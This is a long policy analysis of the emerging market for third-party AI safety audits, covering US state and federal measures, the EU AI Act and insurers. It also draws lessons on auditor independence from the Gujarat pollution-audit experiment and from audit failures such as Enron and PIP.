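| Regime | Who demands proof | Can auditors check the standard? | Cost of going without | Enough recognised auditors? | Benefit of having it | Resulting market |
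|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley attestation | The law | Yes | Breach of securities law | Yes, but four firms dominate | Little beyond compliance | Large |
| GDPR certification | Hardly anyone | Yes, under approved schemes | Almost none | Few | Possibly a lower fine; a legal route for data transfers | Small |
| ISO 9001 | Customers | Yes, for procedures | Lost orders | Yes | Access to customers | Very large |
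| SOC 2 | Business customers | Yes, within a scope the seller chooses | Lost sales | Yes | Fewer questionnaires | Large |
| Payment-card rules | Card companies, by contract | Yes | Penalties or loss of card payments | Yes, because most small merchants assess themselves | The right to take cards | Large |
| CMMC outside assessment | The Pentagon, until July 2026; some large contractors | Yes | Lost contracts | Not for the planned scale | Eligibility for contracts | About 2,000 certificates, then suspension of the requirement |
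| EU medical devices | The law | Mostly | No legal sale | Not at first | Access to the whole EU market | Large, after long delays |
| TRUSTe seal | Nobody in particular | Partly | Little | TRUSTe did the work itself | Visitors' trust | Modest, with worse sites than average |

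## Who is asking for AI audits, by law or by contract

No US law in force in December 2026 requires frontier developers to buy an outside safety audit, but Illinois will require one every year from 2028. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by 31 December. California has passed rules for AI auditors. The EU will require outside approval of some AI systems, but has postponed that requirement. Customers and insurers can ask for proof even where no law requires it.

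### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to mandate third-party audits for large AI developers. California and New York have similar frontier AI laws, but they only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

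The audit duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory can therefore qualify if it belongs to a large company. A company that raises billions from investors but has little revenue is exempt, however capable its model is. Safe Superintelligence might be exempt for this reason.

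The auditor must judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act. Some duties are easy to check, such as reporting a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The most important is to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. An auditor using this definition has no reason to examine a hiring program that discriminates, or a chatbot that harms many people one at a time.

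The framework must state when the developer considers a model's abilities dangerous and what it will do then, but the Act largely lets the developer decide both. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once a model can guide a novice through 80 percent of the steps in making a pathogen. If the model manages 70 percent and the developer releases it without the extra safeguards, the auditor can report substantial compliance, even if most biologists would have set the threshold at 40 percent.

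The auditor must have demonstrated competence, which includes employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make any payment depend on the result. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. It can protect its secrets by forbidding copying, limiting note-taking and making auditors read the material on its premises.

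The report must describe any material departures from the Act, give the reasons for them and make recommendations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, explain the methods used, list the audit staff and their conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Readers will therefore learn more than from an ISO certificate, which shows only that the holder passed, but the redactions could hide the most important details.

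Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and failing to have the audit done counts as a violation, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that an audit thorough enough to catch selective reporting of test results would cost $1 million or more, so a developer could save money by skipping its first audit. Few are likely to try, since repeated violations carry larger penalties and customers would notice the refusal, but even $3 million is only 0.6 percent of the smallest covered developer's revenue. The penalties also don't prevent a developer from releasing a model after a bad report.

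Paid audit work may begin before 2028. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit, as some companies did before their first Sarbanes-Oxley attestation. Latham & Watkins advises choosing an auditor early because few will qualify. Accounting and compliance firms may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. The firm suggests that auditors from cybersecurity or SOC 2 work might learn AI safety in time.

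Any firm that trains staff for these audits takes a risk like the one CMMC assessors took. The Illinois agency that administers the Act can let developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if it considers the federal standards substantially equivalent. According to Levi and colleagues, the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers. A milder federal rule could therefore replace the Illinois audit if the agency accepted it as equivalent.

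### California: rules for auditors without a duty to hire one

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organization (IVO) or lose that status. Applicants will propose their own tests and methods, much as private regulators would in Hadfield and Clark's scheme. But SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

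Earlier drafts offered developers a much better reason to volunteer:

| Version of SB 813 | Who would recognise the assessors | Effect if someone sued over harm |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The attorney general | Certification was a defence to liability, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The attorney general | The court presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the other side rebutted this |
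| July 2026, with proposed amendments | A state agency, using criteria from a new commission | An audit was relevant but not conclusive |
| September 2026, as enacted | The Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

Suppose a certified AI system recommends the wrong dose of a drug and the patient sues its developer for carelessness. Under the first draft, the developer could have defeated the claim by producing the certificate. Under the second, summarised for a state senate committee in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (Burnley, 2025), the patient could have won only by overcoming a presumption that the developer had been careful. Under the enacted law, an audit is one piece of evidence among others, and it could help the patient if the auditor had warned about wrong doses and the developer had done nothing.

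Under the first draft of California's SB 813, certifiers would have sold protection from lawsuits and audited their own independence from the AI industry. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) objected that people who can't be sued have less reason to be careful. It also reported that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and thought that only a handful of organisations were qualified. Certifiers would therefore have had few competitors. Business groups and lawyers who represent consumers both opposed the bill.

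Legal protection would probably have created a market faster than anything in the final law. Developers would have wanted certificates, preferably the easiest to get, even if their customers didn't ask for them. Legislators made weak audits less dangerous by removing the protection, but they also left developers with little reason to buy any audit.

The commission also disappeared, along with the two tiers of safety standards it was supposed to write. The agency will instead look at existing standards and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This partly answers the Chamber of Commerce's complaint that the commission would lack expertise. It also means California will approve assessors without necessarily having its own standard for them to apply.

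The companion law creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Such an audit examines the controls a company needs for its AI to comply with state law, so a researcher who only tests a model for dangerous abilities might not have to register.

Registered auditors must disclose which standards they use and why they think their methods are accurate. They can't audit a system they helped to design. Their reports must say what they didn't examine and where the company gave them too little access, which would make it harder to pass off a narrow audit as a broad one. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. But the law requires no exam or minimum experience, so registration is closer to a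 business licence than to accreditation.

AB 1405 also became weaker on its way through the legislature. An earlier draft would have opened the register in 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. It kept a rule that someone who leaves a company must wait 12 months before auditing anything they had material responsibility for there.

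The law treats licensed accountants as meeting most of its requirements if they follow their profession's own rules on independence and attestation, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This could give accounting firms an early advantage over specialist AI testers, who know more about models but have no comparable professional rules.

California has come close to requiring AI audits several times. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a draft of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have made large developers hire an auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general. A draft of SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, also required regular audits. Legislators removed both requirements before passing the bills. In July 2026, two more bills on companion chatbots, SB 1119 and AB 2023, would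 have required yearly audits under professional standards set by the attorney general. Such a rule could give auditors many clients that have never trained a frontier model.

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, sees the two new laws as infrastructure for future audit requirements, and told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". The infrastructure answers the trade associations' objection that nobody had defined who could be an AI auditor, but companies could use it as little as they use GDPR certification.

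Virginia's HB 797 doesn't appear to create demand for AI audits, since Latham & Watkins describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first of its kind.

### Washington: a draft law and a promise

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that would create much stronger demand for audits than the Illinois law. Its first title covers frontier AI governance. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year, according to the California Assembly committee. The IVO would check compliance with the law, as in Illinois, but would also assess whether the developer's framework, governance and risk monitoring were adequate, so the developer that set its pathogen threshold at 80 percent could fail.

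The draft, which is not yet law, would also have a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license the IVOs, set their standards and conflict-of-interest rules, read their results and suspend any that did poor work. The Center could refer developers to the attorney general. Developers would have to give IVOs unredacted documents and access to staff. This is fairly close to Sarbanes-Oxley, except that the same federal body would both supervise the auditors and receive their findings about developers.

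The White House has chosen a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed a two-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. They should also stop models from breaking into other systems.
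2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on the findings.

A large listed company has the same arrangement for its accounts, with financial controls, an internal audit department, an outside auditor and an audit committee. The accord lacks the legal penalties, detailed auditing standard and public body inspecting the auditors that make outsiders take the arrangement seriously under Sarbanes-Oxley. It also doesn't define a qualified auditor, as Desai complained. "Auditor or evaluator" could mean an accounting firm that reads policies or a research group that tries to make the model misbehave, and the two would find very different things.

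Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord's text says that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who signed the accord, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

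The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December they would hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce how they planned to introduce the internal controls, according to a White House statement reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and aimed to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance.

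The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls to be audited. If an auditor spends January helping a client write those standards, it will later be judging its own advice, which the California law would forbid for a covered audit. The auditor could begin with a general review instead, but then six auditors might each examine different things, and nobody could compare the results.

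Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its promise to hire auditors by signing a contract in December and publishing nothing for years. The task force's chair, director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, also chaired the SEC in 2020, when it exempted low-revenue companies from the Sarbanes-Oxley attestation, so he knows the debate over the value of outside audits.

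Even so, the accord is likely to produce paid audit work sooner than any of the state laws. If all six companies keep their promise, each will have an external auditor a year before Illinois requires one. The contracts they sign could become the model for later rules, because legislators will probably start from what the companies already do.

### The EU lets most suppliers assess themselves

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has the most detailed rules on conformity assessment for AI. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, the supplier does the assessment itself, without an outside audit.

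| High-risk AI system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices | Usually the notified body that examines the product | 2 August 2028 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The supplier, if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
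| Other listed uses, such as hiring, exams, credit scoring and border control | The supplier | 2 December 2027 |

Harmonised standards are European technical standards written to support a particular law. A supplier that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026 and those for products from August 2027, but the standards weren't ready, and in 2026 the EU moved the dates back.

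Progress on standards could shrink the audit market for biometric systems. Suppliers need a notified body as long as they have no suitable standard to follow, but once a standard exists, they can apply it in full and assess themselves. Voluntary ISO certification, by contrast, depends on standards, because a certifier has nothing to sell until somebody has written one.

Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells software for screening job applicants will have to manage risks, keep technical documents, test for accuracy and arrange human oversight, then sign a declaration that it has done so. It may hire consultants to help, as companies did for the GDPR, but the Act won't require it to use an outside certifier. Regulators can check the declaration later and fine the company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules.

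Medical devices do require outside approval, and the notified bodies that grant it already have a long queue. They will have to assess the AI as well as the device, and some will need new staff to do so. The shortage described in the previous section could therefore return in 2028, this time because few people understand both medicine and machine learning.

General-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude fall under separate rules that involve no certificate. The EU's code of practice for developers, published in 2025, commits signatories to independent outside evaluation of models that pose a systemic risk, with exceptions, including one for developers that looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. The Act presumes that a model has the abilities that make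 it a systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the Illinois threshold, so the European rules can apply to developers that the Illinois rules don't cover.

### Customers, insurers and the British estimate

Corporate customers have more influence over most AI suppliers than Illinois will have. A supplier that loses a $5 million contract because it has no certificate loses more than the largest fine for a single violation of Illinois's SB 315. Customers who want proof can ask for ISO/IEC 42001 or for AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents that has backing from insurers. These standards cover far more companies than the frontier laws do, because a firm that builds a customer service agent on another company's model can also be certified. But few customers will pay for evidence about biological weapons risks.

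Insurers could create demand for AI audits by refusing to cover damage caused by AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings that many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for damage caused by generative AI. A business whose ordinary liability policy contains such an exclusion may look for separate cover, and the insurer offering it has good reason to ask for tests or an audit first. Cyber insurance developed in a similar way. But an insurer that doesn't understand a risk can also keep the exclusion and offer no separate cover, which creates no demand for audits.

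The UK government expects this kind of commercial demand to build an industry. In 2024 its technology ministry, DSIT, counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in Britain and estimated they contributed about £1 billion to the economy. It thought their contribution could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035 if the government and industry removed obstacles to growth. That would require growth of about 18 or 19 percent a year.

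The estimate is much too broad to measure the size of an audit market. Only 84 of the 524 firms specialised in AI assurance, and DSIT uses that term to cover software tools, training and advice as well as independent assessment.

Despite the growth forecast, DSIT's 2025 roadmap doesn't require anyone to buy an audit. The ministry planned to bring together professional and technical bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics and describe the skills an assessor needs, which could later support professional certification. It also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods. This plan addresses the supply of competent auditors before the demand for them, whereas the Pentagon and the EU's medical device rules created the demand first. Assessors in Britain could therefore train for work that doesn't come.

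### How the sources of demand compare

These schemes can already be scored on four of the five conditions for a certification market: demand, penalty, benefit and the number of auditors. The fifth, whether an auditor can check whether the standards are met, is a larger question about the technology.

| Source of demand | Demand for outside audits | Penalty for going without | Benefit of having one | Auditors |
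|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law, from 2028 | Strong, from very few companies | Moderate: up to $1 million, then $3 million | Low beyond compliance | Few qualified, but few needed |
| California laws | None from SB 813 or AB 1405 | None | Low: possible evidence in court | Register due by 2029 |
| Federal draft | Strong if enacted, twice a year | Possible referral to the attorney general | Low beyond compliance | None licensed yet |
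| White House accord | Moderate: six companies' promise | Low: embarrassment, political pressure | Moderate: goodwill, perhaps less regulation | No definition of who qualifies |
| EU rules on AI in regulated products | Strong, from 2028 | High: no legal sale | High: access to the EU market | Already stretched in medical devices |
| EU rules on most other high-risk uses | None; suppliers assess themselves | None for lacking an outside audit | Low | Hardly needed |
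| Customers and insurers | Uneven | High where a customer insists | High: sales, sometimes insurance | Established for management systems |

The frontier laws create strong demand for audits, but from few companies, probably about ten; 20 would be surprising. Illinois should have its first official list in 2027, when large frontier developers have to start filing yearly disclosure statements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the obvious candidates. Amazon, Microsoft and a few foreign developers might also be on it, depending on how they train their models and whether they operate in the state.

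If ten developers each bought the cheapest audit described in *Frontier AI Auditing*, they would spend a total of $3 million to $6 million a year. At $1 million each, the total would be $10 million, or $20 million if the federal draft doubled the number of audits. Even if every developer paid $5 million a year for the most thorough kind, the total would be $50 million. The SEC's proposal to exempt some companies from one part of Sarbanes-Oxley could cost accounting firms eight times that amount.

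Ten audits a year would also require far fewer auditors than CMMC needed for its 80,000 contractors, and three or four good teams could probably do the work. But Hadfield and Clark's concern about too few clients applies here. If four auditors shared ten developers, each would have two or three clients, and losing one would cut its income from this work by a third or more. A large accounting firm could bear that loss, but a specialist in AI safety might not survive it.

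The number of clients would grow quickly if legislators extended audit requirements to companies that use AI in hospitals, banks or schools, or if customers began to insist on audits. Those audits would mostly cover particular products and management systems, so an auditor could become very experienced at them without ever auditing a frontier developer.

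## Who pays the auditor and who checks the auditor's work

An auditor of frontier developers may have only two or three clients, and under most of the schemes enacted or proposed so far, those clients will choose and pay the auditor. The value of such a market depends largely on whether auditors lose clients for reporting bad news. If they do, buyers and regulators will mostly see favorable reports. Economists tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a pollution regulator let them change the rules for about half the plants in an audit scheme.

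### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by a firm they hire and pay. The auditors visit three times a year, take air and water samples, and send a report to the state's pollution control board. The scheme had safeguards that would look reasonable in an AI law. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and a firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

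Hardly anyone believed the audit reports on plants' pollution. Plants and auditors told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Taking and analysing the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

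The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A random draw put 233 of them under a reformed system and left 240 under the usual one. Because chance alone decided which plants went where, the reform is the likely cause of any large difference that appeared later. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
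2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges re-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit.
4. In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

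To score accuracy, the researchers took the auditor's reading for each pollutant, subtracted the re-check reading and divided by the standard deviation of the re-check readings. They averaged the results for water pollutants and for air pollutants, then took the average of the two:

score = (Δwater + Δair) / 2

An auditor whose readings matched the re-checks would score 0. One who reported pollution a full standard deviation too low would score −1.

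Late in the second year, the engineers also re-checked a sample of plants under the usual system. The auditors of those plants had no warning that this might happen. The table compares what auditors reported with what the engineers found. "Just under the limit" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

| Readings late in the second year | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
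| Within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |
| Airborne dust just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne dust just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors seem to have invented readings that would pass without attracting attention. The reform cut false passes by about 80 percent but didn't end them. Auditors in the reformed group still reported far too many dust readings just under the limit.

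Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants in the reformed group than at its ordinary clients. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This is probably the most useful finding for designing an AI audit market, because most proposals put a lot of effort into deciding who is fit to audit.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed group than in the comparison group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

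Honest audits reduced pollution because the regulator penalized the worst violators. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in over 70 percent of cases. For plants less than 50 percent above the limit, it did so in under 10 percent. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from an honest report, and they made nearly all the reductions. Without that threat, honest audits might have made the reports accurate without reducing pollution.

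Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the reform contributed because they introduced the parts together. There is some evidence that the bonus helped, since reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when the bonus began. They also argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no re-checks can keep the money without auditing better. If plants still choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency helps auditors win work even when there are re-checks. And an assigned auditor who is paid less than the cost of taking samples will not take them.

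They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced a benefit of $7,300, though they warn that the figures rest on strong assumptions. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the plants or auditors might have learned to bribe the engineers.

Gujarat adopted much of the design. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, the board's revised scheme of January 2015 provided for random allocation of auditors, a preset fee and re-checks by academic experts. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* attributes the change to the experiment. Gujarat's adoption shows that the reform is politically possible. It is also rare, since in 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which someone other than the audited party hired the auditor.

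### What factory auditors report

Many clothing, toy and electronics brands hire private auditors to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, blocked fire exits and unpaid wages. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, obtained the records of one of the world's largest firms in this business. The records covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

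Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry, don't affect the results. Auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand paid. They reported 4 percent fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before.

The makeup of the audit team mattered about as much as who paid. All-female teams reported about 6 percent more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7 percent more. More experienced teams also reported more, though the gain shrank as experience grew. Each extra in-house training course taken by the best-trained member added about 0.14 reported violations, whereas a graduate degree made no detectable difference. Surprise visits found only slightly more violations than announced ones, and that difference could be due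 to chance.

The 8 percent effect is small next to Gujarat's, but the two studies measure different things. A single firm did all the factory audits, so the data can't show what happens when a factory drops a strict firm for a lenient one. The brands also nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, whereas Gujarat's plants chose their auditors and controlled the fee. The comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that letting a company choose its auditor does more damage than having it pay for the audit.

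The factory study has no re-checks either, so a higher count of violations isn't necessarily more accurate. Auditors may have found some of the missing violations but left them out of their reports. Human Rights Watch collected examples from auditors whose clients had asked them to delete findings, or to share the more serious ones only by phone or in separate emails.

The result on returning auditors is hard to act on in AI audits. A new team looks at a developer's systems afresh but may need months to understand them, and there aren't many qualified people to rotate. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for several years for a similar reason, because learning a client's books is expensive.

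### Four failures

Arthur Andersen told investors in its audit opinions that Enron's accounts were sound. In 2000 Enron paid the firm $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. One of the firm's accounting specialists had objected to some of Enron's methods. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen stopped the specialist from advising on the account. That November Enron cut its reported profits for the previous four years by almost $600 million. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because of the judge's instructions to the jury, too late to save the firm. The case was about the shredding,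 so it didn't settle whether the fees had corrupted the audits.

BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm, audited hundreds of companies that filed accounts with the SEC. In May 2024 the SEC found that the firm had deliberately ignored auditing standards in work that went into more than 1,500 filings. Staff had copied old working papers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and accepted permanent bans from this work, and their clients had to find new auditors at short notice. The firm was registered with the PCAOB, whose inspectors had already reported faults in its audits. Inspections improve audits on average, but they didn't stop BF Borgers from producing bad audits on a large scale before the SEC stepped in.

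The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants under a quality system approved by TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. Several hundred thousand women had PIP implants. PIP knew about the certifier's visits in advance, and staff hid the industrial material before them. A French court sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison for fraud. A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the switch. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to read such records, test devices or make surprise visits, though they had to act on evidence that something was wrong. But in 2021 the Paris court of appeal held the certifier liable for negligence. EU rules now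 require certifiers to make surprise visits to device makers at least once every five years.

In 2018 the Brazilian arm of the German company TÜV SÜD declared that a dam holding mining waste near Brumadinho was stable. The dam, owned by the mining company Vale, collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated a safety margin well below the level that specialists recommended, and one of them had predicted in an email that Vale would press them on whether they would sign the declaration. In 2020 state prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, including five from TÜV SÜD. The company denies legal responsibility for the collapse. The SEC accused Vale of misleading investors with fraudulent stability declarations, and Vale settled for $55.9 million in 2023.

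These failures would have needed different remedies. An auditor who was assigned to the company and guaranteed a fee would have found it easier to stand up to Enron or Vale. That wouldn't have helped much with PIP, where the certifier may have been willing to report the fraud but checked paperwork that the manufacturer had prepared. Surprise visits and laboratory tests would have helped more. BF Borgers probably sold many clients a cheap sign-off instead of a proper audit, and only a reviewer who re-did its work and could shut the firm down quickly was likely to stop that.

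The cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often audits fail. Case reports are unlikely to cover a dam that an engineer refused to certify and the owner then repaired. The cases also can't show that the client's money caused each failure, since plenty of auditors are paid the same way and don't sign false reports. They do show that a large fee, an official licence or a respected name isn't enough protection on its own. Gujarat is much better evidence of how much client payment affects audits.

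### Automated compliance and the Delve allegations

In 2026, a dispute arose in the part of the audit market closest to AI companies. Delve, a start-up that had raised $32 million, sells software that automates preparation for SOC 2 security reports and other compliance work. A group of anonymous former customers, writing as DeepDelver, accused it of fabricating audit reports for hundreds of clients. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group used a leaked internal spreadsheet and alleged that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

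Delve denies the accusations, which remain unproven. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with it in April. Infinity Compliance, reposting press coverage, reports that Delve apologised for operational gaps during its rapid growth and offered customers free repeat audits from a new network of auditors. Delve also said that someone posing as a customer had breached its systems. None of this proves fraud, and neither do similar reports, because auditors commonly reuse standard wording. However, two companies with different systems shouldn't have the same test results.

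The customers of the audited companies have the most at stake. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, points out that some of Delve's clients handle American health data and might wrongly believe they were following federal privacy law if their reports were false. A hospital that received a false report would have had little chance of noticing the problem unless it compared the report with several others.

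The usual check on SOC 2 auditors is still peer review by other accounting firms, a system that Sarbanes-Oxley ended for auditors of listed companies. In May 2026 the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reported that the American Institute of CPAs wanted reviewers to pay more attention to SOC 2 reports because firms were producing more and more of them. Several proposals for AI assurance would build on SOC 2 and would inherit peer review unless somebody added stricter oversight.

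### Paying and assigning AI auditors

The Illinois ban on results-based pay prevents the most blatant arrangement, a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

A simple inequality shows why that matters. An auditor who thinks only about money will soften a report if

r × F > c × L

Here r is how much a harsh report lowers the auditor's chance of being rehired, F is the future profit from that client, c is the chance that a re-check exposes a softened report, and L is what the auditor would then lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is worth $2 million in future profit and that a harsh report lowers the chance of keeping that client by 40 percentage points. Softening the report saves the auditor $800,000 on average. If exposure would cost $6 million in lost business and has a 5 percent chance of happening, the expected penalty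 is $300,000, so softening the report is profitable. At a 20 percent chance, the expected penalty is $1.2 million, so softening the report loses money.

Banning results-based pay doesn't change this inequality, because the auditor still wants to be rehired. Assigning auditors brings r close to zero. Re-checks raise c, and a credible threat to remove a licence raises L. That threat is weaker against a large accounting firm if the firm earns little of its income from AI audits and a scandal in that work wouldn't spread to the rest of its business. It is weaker still if the government can't do without the firm, as with the Big Four.

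Most real auditors also care about their reputation and the truth. Pressure on them usually comes through arguments over details. In Desai's example, an evaluator finds a serious security flaw in a frontier model, and the developer disputes the finding or tries to narrow the scope of the work. An evaluator who concedes a little on scope may not consider it dishonest. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start and to submit to independent quality review, which would make such concessions easier to spot.

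Pooled funding, which Anthropic's 2026 policy framework suggests, would break the direct link between a developer and its auditor's income. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit run the pool, with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid the antitrust problems of competitors pooling money. The non-profit would set entry requirements for assessors, such as good security and a record of finding weaknesses in models, and keep a list of approved methods that could change with the technology. The plan follows the example of the AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute initially ran on the industry's behalf.

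Paying auditors from a pooled fund does little if developers can still choose their auditor. Duflo and colleagues made this point about Gujarat, where plants would still have had good reason to shop around if auditors had been paid centrally but not assigned at random. If contributions are voluntary and one developer supplies 40 percent of the fund, its managers will also be sensitive to that developer's complaints. A compulsory levy, like the one that funds the PCAOB, avoids this problem but requires a law.

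The Federation of American Scientists proposal comes closest to the Gujarat design. Congress would create a neutral federal clearinghouse that accredits AI auditors against minimum standards, collects fees from developers and assigns auditors to audits. The government would oversee the audit firms directly. The proposal compares this with crash tests and drug approval, where the public doesn't rely on the manufacturer's word.

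The fee structure is opt-in, whereas the plants in the Gujarat experiment had to accept the auditor they were given. A developer that expects a bad report could stay out, or leave after the first one, unless a law or a big customer required it to participate. Random assignment also needs enough candidates. If four teams can audit a frontier model and two have conflicts of interest, the clearinghouse has only two to choose from, and the developer can guess which one it will get.

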